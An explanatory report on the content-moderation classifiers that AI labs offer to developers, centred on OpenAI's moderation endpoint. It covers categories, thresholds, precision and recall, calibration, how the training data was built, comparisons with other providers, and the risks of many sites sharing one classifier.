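# Safety classifiers that AI labs offer to outside developers: what they do and who governs them

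## What a moderation endpoint does

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that checks whether content, usually text or an image, falls into a defined category of harm such as hate, self-harm or graphic violence. AI labs train these models for their own products, for example to flag dangerous requests to a chatbot and answers it should not give. Some labs also offer their classifiers, or closely related models, to outside developers as downloads or as an online service.

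A moderation endpoint is a web address to which a program sends content and from which it receives the classifier's judgement. A developer who runs a discussion forum or a homework helper can connect to one with a few lines of code. The alternative is to collect examples of harmful content, pay people to label them and train a model. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented OpenAI's endpoint as a way for developers to skip that work. Inworld, an early customer, used it to keep AI-driven virtual characters suitable for their audiences.

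### Scores, thresholds and errors

Every classifier works from a taxonomy, a list of harm categories with their definitions. OpenAI's has thirteen categories, some of which are subcategories of others, such as "violence/graphic" under "violence". The classifier gives the content a score between 0 and 1 for each category, with higher scores indicating greater confidence that the content belongs in it.

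To turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, someone has to set a threshold above which content is flagged. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of a course for programmers, illustrates this with a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. The filter treats both as spam at a threshold of 0.5, but the same model catches only the first at 0.95.

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is harmless content with a flag on it, and a false negative is harmful content without one. How much each kind matters depends heavily on how rare the harm is, and in ordinary traffic it is very rare. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, found self-harm in only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled at OpenAI. In 100,000 prompts, that makes 40. Suppose that a classifier catches 90% of those 40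 and wrongly flags 1% of everything else (both rates are invented for the example). The counts, rounded, come out like this:

| | Prompts with self-harm | Prompts without |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 36 | 1,000 |
| No flag | 4 | 98,960 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless content that gets a flag: 1,000 out of 99,960, or 1%.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful content that the classifier misses: 4 out of 40, or 10%.
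- Recall is the share of harmful content that it catches: 36 out of 40, or 90%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 36 out of 1,036, or about 3.5%.

Even with a false positive rate of only 1%, a reviewer who works through the classifier's flags has to open about 29 prompts to find one real case. Much of this is because real cases are rare in the traffic. In another random sample, Markov and colleagues attached at least one harmful label to 3.4% of items. If the same invented error rates applied to all kinds of harm at that frequency, precision would be about 76%. Precision measured on one service is therefore a poor guide to precision on another where harm is more or less common.

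Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because a program that never flagged anything would classify about 99.96% of these prompts correctly. Google warns against relying on accuracy for rare events for this reason.

Raising the threshold usually removes false positives and adds false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. In content moderation, false positives (legitimate speech that gets flagged) are called over-moderation, and false negatives (harmful speech that gets through) are called under-moderation. A service that offers help to people in crisis may accept many false alarms to avoid missing anyone, while a forum that deletes posts automatically can tolerate far fewer.

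A score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about eight in ten items that score 0.8 are harmful. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) reports that the new model's scores are better calibrated than the old one's. Even a well-calibrated score measures confidence, not severity, so a mild but unmistakable insult can score higher for harassment than an ambiguous threat.

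### One call to the endpoint

A developer's program sends OpenAI a request that names a model and contains the content. OpenAI's *Create moderation*, the technical reference for the call, allows a single text, a list of texts, or text and images together. An image can travel as a web address or as data inside the request, up to 20 MB. The reply has four main fields:

- `flagged` is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful, and false otherwise.
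- `categories` gives a true or false for each of the thirteen categories.
- `category_scores` gives the score for each category.
- `category_applied_input_types` shows whether each score applies to the text, the image or both.

*Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to the service, uses a single frame from a war film as its worked example. The endpoint gives the frame a violence score of 0.860 and marks that category true. It gives graphic violence a score of 0.377 and marks that category false. No other category comes close to being flagged, and the sexual score is about 0.0000002. The overall `flagged` field is still true because one flagged category out of thirteen is enough.

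The reply does not include the threshold for flagging a category. In the two sample replies that OpenAI publishes, graphic violence is not flagged at 0.377 in the film frame but is flagged at 0.843 in the other sample. If both came from the same version of the model, the threshold for that category lies between those scores.

The fourth field helps prevent a developer who looks only at the scores from mistaking an unassessed category for a clean result. Seven of the thirteen categories, including harassment, hate and sexual content involving minors, work on text only. For the film frame, the reply shows an empty list beside each of them because the model did not assess the picture for those harms. According to the guide, these categories score 0 when an image arrives without text, though the sample shows tiny values, such as 0.001 for harassment. A hateful cartoon sent without text would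 therefore get a hate score of roughly zero. OpenAI tells developers never to send known or suspected images of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to this model, and points approved organisations to a separate classifier.

The service does not accept audio or video. Developers have to transcribe voice recordings first, which loses tone of voice. They have to submit video as still frames, as in OpenAI's example.

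The endpoint is free. OpenAI limits how many requests a customer can send in a given time, but its *Is the Moderation endpoint free to use?* confirms that calls do not count towards a customer's monthly usage limits. In 2022 OpenAI offered the endpoint only for content generated through its own API (application programming interface, the channel through which outside software uses the company's models), and Markov and colleagues stated that OpenAI did not support monitoring third-party traffic. Developers on the company's forum later noticed, in *Can I use Open AI Moderation API agaist non-Open AI content?*, that the documentation had dropped this restriction. By September 2024 OpenAI described the new model as free for all developers.

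### What the developer does with the answer

The endpoint only returns a judgement. The developer's own software takes any action that follows, such as letting the content through, blocking it, sending it to a person, deleting a post or suspending an account.

How to handle the war-film frame depends on the product. A film archive would allow it, while a picture-sharing app for young children would probably block it. A news site might want an editor to review it, because the endpoint receives only the image, with no information about where it came from or why someone posted it. Text raises the same problem. Markov and colleagues give the example of "I will kill you", which their taxonomy labels as violence but which may be unobjectionable in a novel.

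Developers can also ignore the provider's flag and set their own thresholds on the scores. A developer might allow everything below 0.4, block everything above 0.9 and send the rest to a moderator, who would then review the film frame, which scored 0.86. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, older documentation for the commenting tool Talk, describes a gentler design. Talk took its scores from Perspective API, Google's service for rating online comments, and used a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose post scored above the threshold got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. The new version appeared as normal if it scored below the threshold; otherwise, Talk held it for a human moderator, who saw the score and made the decision.

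OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint, and it warns that developers may need to recalibrate policies built on the scores. A developer's own threshold that sent 50 posts a day to moderators could send a different number after an upgrade, even if what users write hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Moderations* lists a dated version of the model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which a developer can request by name instead of the one labelled "latest".

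### Scores that arrive with a generated answer

Many developers use OpenAI's models both to generate text and to check it. Until mid-2026, they had to make a separate call for each. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company added inline moderation on 4 June 2026, which lets a developer add one setting to a text-generation request and receive moderation results for both the user's input and the model's output along with the generated text.

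The arrangement saves a call, but it does not stop flagged input from reaching the model. The model generates its answer whatever the input scores, and the developer's software has to read the results before it shows the answer to anyone. In *New feature*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer objected that the model has already processed the user's input by the time the score arrives, and that the developer's account bears the risk if that input breaks OpenAI's rules. A reply accepted this description and recommended the standalone endpoint for anyone who wants to screen input first. Another participant valued the feature for chains of calls, where one answer becomes the next prompt and a separate check at every step would be a burden. Inline scores suit developers who mainly worry about what users will see, but they do little for those who need to keep certain inputs away from the model.

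Four further limits affect how a developer has to build around the feature.

Streamed answers are the most awkward to moderate. Chat products often display an answer word by word as the model produces it, but the moderation scores arrive only once the whole answer is complete. The developer can hold the text back until then and lose the speed of streaming, or show it immediately and risk having to withdraw something the user has already read.

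A moderation endpoint can flag a model's refusal. An answer that declines to explain how to build a weapon still discusses weapons, and the classifier may flag it for that reason. Software that blocks every flagged answer will therefore sometimes replace a refusal with an error message. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block.

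A check can also fail, in which case the reply contains an error instead of scores. A program that looks only for a flag may then treat the content as clean, so the developer has to test for the error first and decide in advance what to do with unchecked content.

Finally, inline moderation only partly covers tools, the outside functions (such as a web search or a database query) that a model can call. It scores what the model sends to a tool and what the tool returns, when these appear in the conversation. It does not score the tools' names, their descriptions, the schemas that define their format, or the schemas that set the format of the model's answer.

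### Checks that the developer does not choose

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the moderation endpoint, but the developer decides whether to call it and what to do with the result. OpenAI also runs classifiers on the traffic through its models, whether or not the developer requests it.

OpenAI began sorting requests by risk level with GPT-5. A customer whose traffic repeatedly reaches a high level gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the customer loses access to the model. Developers can give each end user a code, called a "safety identifier", so that OpenAI can act against one person instead of the whole organisation. It may delay that person's streamed answers while it runs extra checks, or block the identifier, and it currently cannot unblock one. OpenAI applies these restrictions to risky or suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.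 Similar rules cover cybersecurity, where it may temporarily revoke access once suspicious traffic passes a set threshold. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of an extra check does not in itself mean the company has found a violation.

OpenAI also handles data differently in the two systems. By default, it logs API use to look for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a risk of harm requires it. The logs may include prompts, answers and the outputs of its classifiers. For the moderation endpoint, the company lists no such retention and no use of the data for training. It checks for CSAM in images that customers submit to its generative models, and keeps any suspected match for manual review, even if the customer's contract otherwise rules out storage.

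Other providers have similar systems. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs classifiers on customers' prompts and the models' answers to detect abuse.

None of the endpoint's thirteen categories is specifically about biology or hacking, although "illicit", which covers advice on breaking the law, will catch some requests on those subjects. A developer could therefore screen every message through the endpoint and act on every flag, and the lab could still cut off their access because of requests that no category covers.

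### Timeline

- 2017: Google's Jigsaw unit launches Perspective API, which scores online comments for toxicity.
- 10 August 2022: OpenAI launches its moderation endpoint, for text only.
- 26 September 2024: OpenAI releases the model that handles both text and images.
- October 2025: OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model that applies a policy written by the developer.
- 16 November 2026: OpenAI opens its CSAM image classifier to approved organisations, as recorded in OpenAI's *Release notes*.

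## How categories and thresholds are chosen and documented

OpenAI defines what belongs in each category of its safety classifier and sets the threshold, the score at which a category changes from false to true. It publishes short definitions of the categories but not the thresholds. Several other providers let developers set the thresholds.

### OpenAI's thirteen categories

OpenAI has six main categories, each with one or two subcategories:

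| Category | What it covers | Subcategories | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | threatening: also involves violence or serious harm | Text |
| hate | Hatred based on race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability | threatening: also involves violence or serious harm to the group | Text |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | violent: also refers to violence or to getting a weapon | Text |
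| self-harm | Promotion or depiction of suicide, cutting or eating disorders | intent: the speaker is doing it or plans to; instructions: how to do it, or encouragement | Text and images |
| sexual | Material meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services | minors: involves anyone under 18 | Text and images (minors: text) |
| violence | Death, violence or physical injury | graphic: the same in graphic detail | Text and images |

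OpenAI distinguishes hate from harassment by the target. An attack on people for their religion is hate, while the same words aimed at chess players, an example OpenAI gives, are harassment. OpenAI's list of protected traits doesn't include age, so a post arguing that nobody should hire old people would be harassment at most. Microsoft gives almost the same sentence as an example of medium-severity hate for its own classifier.

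Some of OpenAI's category definitions depend on the purpose of the text, while others depend only on its subject. The sexual category covers content meant to arouse or to promote sexual services, and it exempts sex education. The violence category has no such condition, so a news report about a bombing fits the definition as well as a threat does. The illicit category covers advice on wrongdoing, but OpenAI's example, "how to shoplift", reads more like a question than an answer, so developers can expect the classifier to flag requests for such advice as well as the advice itself.

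OpenAI's moderation endpoint began assessing images in September 2024, but only for six categories. OpenAI was then working on extending image assessment to the remaining categories, but in June 2026 the endpoint still covered only the original six.

### What other providers offer

Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the French lab Mistral AI run comparable services. Microsoft's has one API call for text and another for images (*What is Azure AI Content Safety?*). Google Cloud has two products. One is an API call that scores text (*Moderate text*), and the other, Model Armor, screens what goes into and comes out of a language model (*Model Armor overview*). Amazon Web Services (AWS) puts its filters in Guardrails, part of the Bedrock service through which it sells access to language models. *GuardrailContentFilter* lists the filter types. Mistral's service classifies only text (*Moderation & Guardrailing*).

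Anthropic does not appear to offer a dedicated moderation endpoint. A developer who wants to moderate content with its models has to write the instructions for Claude, its general-purpose model.

| Service | Categories | Form of the result | Who sets the threshold | Price | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 13 | Score from 0 to 1, and a flag | OpenAI for the flag; developers can set their own on the scores | Free | Dated model names and a "latest" name |
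| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | 4: hate and fairness, sexual, violence, self-harm | Severity: safe, low, medium or high | Developer | Free monthly amount, then paid | API versions; Microsoft deprecates the old one 90 days after a compatible successor |
| Google Cloud, text moderation | 16, including topics such as health and politics | Confidence from 0 to 1, no flag | Developer | Free monthly amount, then paid | API version ("v1") |
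| Google Cloud, Model Armor | 5: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content, CSAM | Confidence: low, medium or high | Developer, except that the CSAM filter is always on | Free tier, then paid by length | No model version in the overview |
| AWS, Bedrock Guardrails | 6: insults, hate, sexual, violence, misconduct, prompt attacks | Confidence: none, low, medium or high; newer checks score from 0 to 1 | Developer | Not in the technical reference | No model version in the technical reference |
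| Mistral AI, moderation service | 11 | Score from 0 to 1, and a flag | Mistral for the default; developers can override it | Free | Dated model names and a "latest" name |

A service with a longer list of categories does not necessarily catch more harm. Many of Google's sixteen categories, such as religion, finance, law and public safety, are topics rather than harms. A high score for "Health" only means that the text is about health. Mistral's health category, by contrast, covers tailored medical advice, which a company might not want its chatbot to give. Microsoft has no separate category for harassment and puts bullying under hate.

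Most of the services report how confident the model is that content belongs in a category, while Microsoft grades how severe the content is. A developer who wants to allow mild violence and block gore can do so directly with Microsoft's levels. With a confidence score, the developer needs a separate category for the severe cases, such as OpenAI's "violence/graphic". Microsoft's four named levels are based on a numerical scale from 0 to 7, according to Mozilla.ai's *Azure Content Safety*, the documentation for a tool that connects to Microsoft's service.

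Microsoft publishes much longer definitions than OpenAI, with examples at every severity level that show how much judgement goes into a grade. One example of low-severity self-harm is a plea for advice from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide. The scale grades the text, not the danger to its writer, so a crisis service that looked only at "high" results would miss this person. The levels also overlap, with personal experiences of self-harm appearing under both low and medium.

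Microsoft classifies images depicting the "No Hate Speech" movement as low severity in its hate category. In one of its deployment options, Microsoft by default filters image models at low severity and above, and text models at medium and above. If the classifier follows its definitions, the default for images would block material from a campaign against hate speech.

A "high" setting has opposite effects on different services. A high threshold at Microsoft, or in Model Armor, lets through everything except the clearest or worst cases. At Amazon the developer sets a filter strength instead, and AWS says that raising it makes the filter more likely to catch harmful content. Microsoft's guide labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", though by its own description low flags the most content and high the least. Amazon's newer checks return a number named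 `severityScore`, which AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* defines as the strength of the match to a category, so it may be closer to confidence than to severity.

Price matters most to services with many short messages. Google bills text moderation in units of 100 characters, rounded up, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language pricing* sets the free allowance at 50,000 units a month. A forum could check 50,000 one-line comments for free, but a 1,000-character post uses ten units. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* also lists charges by volume above a free amount. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation* (2024) gave a price of $0.10 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters long), but the company's *Pricing* now lists the successor as free.

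Mistral's "custom guardrails" also address a problem that OpenAI's inline moderation does not solve, by checking the user's input before it reaches the language model and blocking the request if a score passes the developer's threshold for that category. The refusal shows both the score and the threshold. In Mistral's example, a sexual-content score of 0.3 exceeds a threshold of 0.1. Developers can also choose to block everything when the moderation check itself fails. The guardrails cover only input, so a developer who also wants to check the model's answers needs a second call.

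### How OpenAI built its taxonomy and training data

Markov and colleagues describe how OpenAI made its 2022 classifier. OpenAI still refers developers to their paper for details of how it collects and labels data for the current model, which it built on the much larger GPT-4o.

They began with five broad categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. They then divided the first three into finer classes, some of which cover content the classifier should not flag. For hate, the most severe class covers threats and calls for violence, and the next covers derogatory stereotypes and support for hateful statements. Two more classes cover permitted content, namely neutral mentions of a group and hateful remarks quoted in order to comment on them. The finer classes reduced disagreement among the annotators who labelled the data by settling many awkward cases in advance.

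The 2022 model returned only eight scores: one for each broad category, and one each for sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence. OpenAI has since added the other five. Its public definitions omit most of the classes of content that should pass. In 2022 the company meant to let through neutral depictions of violence in context, but the current definition of violence has no such exception. Developers cannot tell from the definition whether OpenAI changed the rule or only shortened the text.

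Markov and colleagues acknowledge that much of their data came from a US-centric context and that they designed the taxonomy to fit it. The class for sexual acts that would be illegal in real life mostly followed US law.

A classifier can help find more training examples only after it has been trained on some, and public datasets contained little on self-harm or graphic violence. OpenAI therefore had GPT-3, its language model at the time, write the first examples from templates. One template is for a forum post in which a teenage girl describes a friend's self-harm. The post must include the word "camera" but not the phrase "self-harm". Random details like these made the texts more varied, and banning the obvious phrase makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by looking for that phrase alone.

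Next came real traffic, meaning what customers sent to OpenAI's models. Because harmful messages are rare, labelling a random sample wastes most of the annotators' time. OpenAI used active learning instead, a method in which the current model helps to choose what people label next:

1. Draw a large random sample of traffic, mask personal information and score every item with the latest classifier.
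2. Select some items at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
3. Have annotators label the selection, add it to the training data, train a new classifier and start again.

In an experiment with this cycle, each round scored 500,000 items and chose about 2,000. Around 40% of the chosen items were harmful in some way, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the chosen items and 0.09% of the random sample, or 37 examples versus about two in a batch of 2,000.

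The annotators worked for outside vendors and followed written instructions with many examples. OpenAI held regular sessions to settle cases where annotators disagreed with its own auditors. For each category, the auditors checked ten items that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model scored above 0.5. They did not use a random sample because most of the text was harmless, and even careless annotators would agree with them on it nearly all the time. They then calculated F1, which combines precision and recall, using their own labels as the correct answers.

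To find remaining labelling mistakes, OpenAI split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and had it score the other half. Auditors checked a portion of the cases where the model and the label disagreed. If more than 30% of those were wrong, annotators relabelled all the disputed items.

This process makes labels consistent with OpenAI's policy, but not necessarily with what other people consider harmful. Markov and colleagues cite Waseem's 2016 study of hate speech, in which researchers, amateurs and expert annotators agreed only 14% of the time. They also warn that settling disagreements by majority vote can silence the minorities the speech is about.

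The early classifiers gave high hate scores to text containing a "#" sign, probably because much of the academic data on hate consisted of tweets. They also rated the phrase "black women." on its own as hateful with high confidence. OpenAI responded with more synthetic text, this time in contrasting pairs. A template such as "[subject] is selfish" produced a hateful example when the subject was a group of people and a harmless one when it was an object, such as a black blanket. The model then had to learn the combination of insult and group, because neither alone was enough to predict the label. Markov and colleagues report that this reduced the bias without eliminating it, and outside tests have since measured how much remains.

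### AUPRC, the measure OpenAI reports

OpenAI reports accuracy as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier has one precision value and one recall value at each threshold, and plotting precision against recall for all thresholds produces the curve. The highest possible AUPRC is 1.

AUPRC is higher when a classifier ranks harmful messages above harmless ones. In an invented example, two out of ten messages are harmful, and a classifier gives one of them its highest score and the other its third-highest. A reviewer who starts with the highest score and works down finds the first harmful message immediately, when precision is 1 out of 1, and the second after three messages, when precision is 2 out of 3. The average of these two values, 0.83, is a standard estimate of AUPRC. If the two harmful messages had the two highest scores, it would be 1. In a large test with the same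 mix, a classifier that gave out scores at random would get about 0.2, the share of messages that are harmful.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, uses only the order of a classifier's scores. If a provider halved every score, AUPRC would stay the same, but developers who kept their old thresholds would flag fewer items. AUPRC also depends on the share of test items that are harmful, so an AUPRC of 0.7 is impressive when 1% are harmful and poor when 60% are.

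Markov and colleagues used this measure to test what each kind of training data contributed. A model trained on about 90,000 public examples had an average AUPRC of 0.417 for hateful content in OpenAI's traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised it to 0.551, and adding 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.843. For graphic violence, the synthetic examples lowered the score from 0.165 to 0.093, and the real traffic then raised it to 0.443. For self-harm, the score rose from 0.063 to 0.086 with the synthetic examples and then to 0.621 with the real traffic.

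The test items came from the same traffic as the last batch of training data, so the comparison favours that batch. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a lab's main advantage in building these tools is its access to real conversations, which outside developers can't copy as they can the templates.

### The developer information sheet of June 2026

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), dated 2 June, is a four-page account of the current model. It gives an AUPRC for each of the thirteen categories, on text alone. The test data came from a public collection that OpenAI released in 2022, and Markov and colleagues had reported results for the first model on the same collection:

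| Category | 2022 model | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| sexual/minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| violence/graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| self-harm/intent | – | 0.826 |
| self-harm/instructions | – | 0.673 |
| harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| harassment/threatening | – | 0.637 |
| hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| hate/threatening | 0.727 | 0.711 |
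| illicit | – | 0.747 |
| illicit/violent | – | 0.725 |

The newer model is much better on harassment and graphic violence, and level or slightly worse on hate and sexual content. The comparison is rough because OpenAI may have changed its labels or definitions between the two tests, and differences of one or two hundredths may not be meaningful. OpenAI says the newer model improved most in languages other than English, but the table barely reflects this because only about 4% of the 2022 test items were in those languages.

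Every subcategory scores lower than its parent category. Threatening harassment scores lowest, at 0.637, though a developer may care about it more than about ordinary insults. The lower scores may be partly because AUPRC tends to fall as a category gets rarer, even if the classifier is equally good at distinguishing messages that belong in the category from those that don't. OpenAI does not give the number of harmful items in each category, so readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from rarity and how much from weaker classification.

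The most serious omission is that OpenAI does not disclose the thresholds behind the `flagged` field, or the precision and recall they produce. Developers who rely on this field, which is the simplest way to use the service, therefore have no published error rate for it. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not provide one because it averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

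The sheet also has no results for images, although six categories cover them. OpenAI does not break down its results by language or by the group a text mentions, and says only that accuracy improved across forty languages. The "Fairness and Bias" section repeats the 2022 paper's reported rise from 0.417 to 0.551. Those figures describe an earlier model and measure how well it ranked hateful content overall, not whether harmless posts about one group are wrongly flagged more often than harmless posts about another.

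The test results in the sheet are also older than its date. OpenAI ran the tests for the model's release on 26 September 2024 and notes that they do not cover later datasets or models. In the sheet, OpenAI names Perspective API as the baseline for comparison but includes no Perspective scores. It also does not say who labelled the test items for the five categories that did not exist in 2022.

### What calibration adds

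AUPRC measures how well a classifier ranks harmful content above harmless content, but not whether its scores are accurate probabilities. A classifier that gave every harmful message 0.2 and every harmless one 0.1 would have a perfect AUPRC, but its scores would be badly calibrated. To check calibration, a developer can collect the messages that scored around 0.8, have people label them and see whether about 80% are harmful.

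A classifier that is well calibrated on one service may not be on another. For example, a classifier might be perfectly calibrated on a forum where 5% of posts are harmful, so that 80% of the posts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. If it is moved to a forum where 0.5% of posts are harmful, and harmful and harmless posts each look the same as before, only about 28% of the posts it scores at 0.8 will be harmful. Harmful posts are about ten times rarer relative to harmless ones on the second forum, so the odds that a post with that score is harmful fall from 4 to 1 to about 0.38 to 1.

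Active learning creates the same problem inside a lab. If two-fifths of the newly labelled examples are harmful but only 3.4% of real traffic is, a model trained on them will tend to overestimate harm unless its makers correct for the difference. OpenAI announced better calibration for the 2024 model, but neither the announcement nor the 2026 sheet gives a calibration figure or describes the mix of traffic it applies to. Developers who want to treat a score as a probability have to check it against their own users' messages.

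### Why the threshold is a policy choice

In an invented example, a service receives a million messages, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful, and the developer is choosing between two thresholds for the same classifier. At the lower threshold, recall is 90% and the false positive rate is 2%. At the higher threshold, recall is 70% and the false positive rate is 0.2%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
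|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught | 4,500 | 3,500 |
| Harmful messages missed | 500 | 1,500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 19,900 | 1,990 |
| Precision | 18% | 64% |

The higher threshold flags 17,910 fewer harmless messages but misses 1,000 more harmful ones, so it avoids about 18 false flags for each additional miss. The lower threshold is better only if a miss is more than 18 times worse than a false flag, as it could be on a crisis service. Staffing also matters, because at 30 seconds per flag, moderators would need about 203 hours to review the flags from the lower threshold and 46 hours to review those from the higher one.

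A provider that ships a default threshold makes a choice for everyone who uses it, because no property of the classifier determines where the threshold should be. Mistral at least discloses that it chooses the threshold that performs best on an internal test set. It does not specify what "best" means, and which threshold performs best can depend on how much harmful content the test set contains.

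F1, the measure that OpenAI's auditors used, is a common choice for this purpose. On the million messages above, F1 is 0.31 at the lower threshold and 0.67 at the higher one. If half the messages were harmful, as in some test sets, and each threshold kept the same recall and false positive rate, F1 would be 0.94 at the lower threshold and 0.82 at the higher one. Choosing the threshold with the best F1 on such a test set could therefore lead a real service to flag far too many harmless messages.

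For Model Armor, Google recommends starting with the high setting for hate speech and harassment. It advises against "low and above" for general content because that setting may block harmless messages, but suggests using it cautiously to detect attempts to manipulate the model, where a single miss can do serious harm. Google also offers an "inspect only" mode, which records what the filter would have blocked without blocking it, so developers can count false positives before the filter affects users.

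Misses are harder to count because they are among the messages the filter did not flag. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a developer would have to label about 20,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones and estimate recall from them. Few small developers will do this, so many will probably keep the provider's threshold.

### Version names and recalibration

Even a carefully chosen threshold is right for only one version of a model. OpenAI's dated model name keeps a developer on one version, but the "latest" name is an alias that OpenAI can point to a newer model at any time. OpenAI's sample code uses the alias, so a developer who copies it will automatically get improvements and any shift in the scores.

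OpenAI promised in 2024 that scores would be "significantly more consistent" across future models, but it still warns developers that they may need to recalibrate. Developers have had little chance to test the promise, because in June 2026 OpenAI still described the September 2024 model as its moderation model.

According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411*, the company has deprecated that version and tells developers to move to its first replacement, mistral-moderation-2603. The new model splits the old category "Dangerous and Criminal Content" in two and adds one for jailbreaking, meaning attempts to get round a model's safety rules. A program that set a threshold for the old combined category needs two new ones. If it looks for the old name in the reply and treats a missing entry as harmless, it will stop catching that content without producing an error.

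A dated name therefore gives developers time to adjust, and the provider decides how much. Microsoft's 90-day period applies to versions of its API, which fix the format of requests and replies. Its overview gives no dated names for the models behind them, so a developer could keep the same API version and be unable to tell from its name whether the classifier had changed. Unannounced changes also undermine research that compares scores over time.

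Before switching versions, a developer can run the old and new models on the same labelled messages and adjust the new model's threshold until the balance of misses and false flags is acceptable again. This works only while both versions are available.

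## The case for a free classifier service run by the lab

Building a classifier takes far more work than using a lab's, though a developer who uses one still has to choose thresholds and keep up with new versions. A two-person company that makes a homework helper has no examples of students writing about self-harm before it launches, and probably no moderators to label them afterwards. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), a paper on equal opportunity, gives this lack of resources as one reason so many organisations use the same automated systems.

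Markov and colleagues at OpenAI expected its moderation endpoint to let developers use AI with confidence in sensitive settings such as education, where they otherwise could not. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues note in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) that sharing a classifier also spreads its cost over many users. Because the endpoint is free, price is hardly a reason for a developer to go without moderation, although OpenAI sets rate limits that depend on how much a customer uses its services.

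When a lab upgrades its classifier, every customer can benefit. In a test of 40 languages, OpenAI found that its 2024 model did better than the previous one in 98% of them, with an overall gain of 42%. The largest gain was in Telugu, where the result was 6.4 times the old one. If that factor refers to AUPRC, the metric in OpenAI's chart, which has a maximum of 1, the old model scored no higher than 0.16 in Telugu. A small Telugu forum that could not have produced this improvement itself could get it by changing the model name in its requests.

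Labs also cite their scale, since they see more misuse than any single site does. Real traffic contributed most to the accuracy of OpenAI's 2022 classifier. Since 1 March 2023, however, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in, and it keeps nothing that developers send to the moderation endpoint. If a new slur spreads across a thousand forums that use the endpoint, OpenAI will not learn of it from their requests. It has to rely on customers who opt in and, presumably, on its own consumer products.

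A shared classifier is also easier to inspect. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that when every employer uses the same hiring algorithm, discrimination may be easier to find and remove because outcomes depend directly on a single ranking. Similarly, researchers need to find a fault in a widely used moderation classifier only once, and the provider can then fix it for every site that relies on it.

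### The same mistake on every site

The drawback is that the fault affects all of those sites until someone fixes it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it would get a fresh judgement of who is best among those left. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

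This result does not carry over to moderation, because websites do not compete for comments the way firms compete for staff. Several forums can publish the same comment. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention, but do not model, a concern that does carry over, which is that every employer could reject the same applicant because they all use the same algorithm.

Bommasani and colleagues call this outcome homogenization. An invented example shows how it works. Three sites each wrongly block 2% of harmless messages, and the same 100,000 people each post one harmless message on every site. The sites either share one classifier, which gives each person the same result everywhere, or use three classifiers whose errors are independent:

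| | One shared classifier | Three independent classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks in total | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| People with at least one wrongful block | 2,000 | 5,881 |
| People with a wrongful block on all three sites | 2,000 | about 1 |

The classifiers are equally accurate in both columns, so measuring the accuracy of any single classifier would not reveal the difference. Bommasani and colleagues measure it by dividing the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if errors were independent. The ratio is 1 for the independent classifiers and 2,500 for the shared one.

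Independent errors affect almost three times as many people, so preferring them means judging that being blocked on every site is much worse than being blocked on one. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, defend this judgement by arguing that going from no acceptances to one usually matters far more than going from one to two. This argument is convincing for job applications and for someone looking for a support group online, but less so for a joke that three gaming forums refuse to publish.

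However, using different providers would not make errors independent. Toups and colleagues studied commercial services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others on eleven datasets. None was a moderation classifier, and the closest were three services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. On one dataset, their error rates were 7.8%, 9.5% and 12.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.09% of the texts. They were all wrong on 3.9%, which is half of the texts the best service got wrong. If moderation services' errors overlap as much, about 1,000 people in the example would still be blocked on all three sites.

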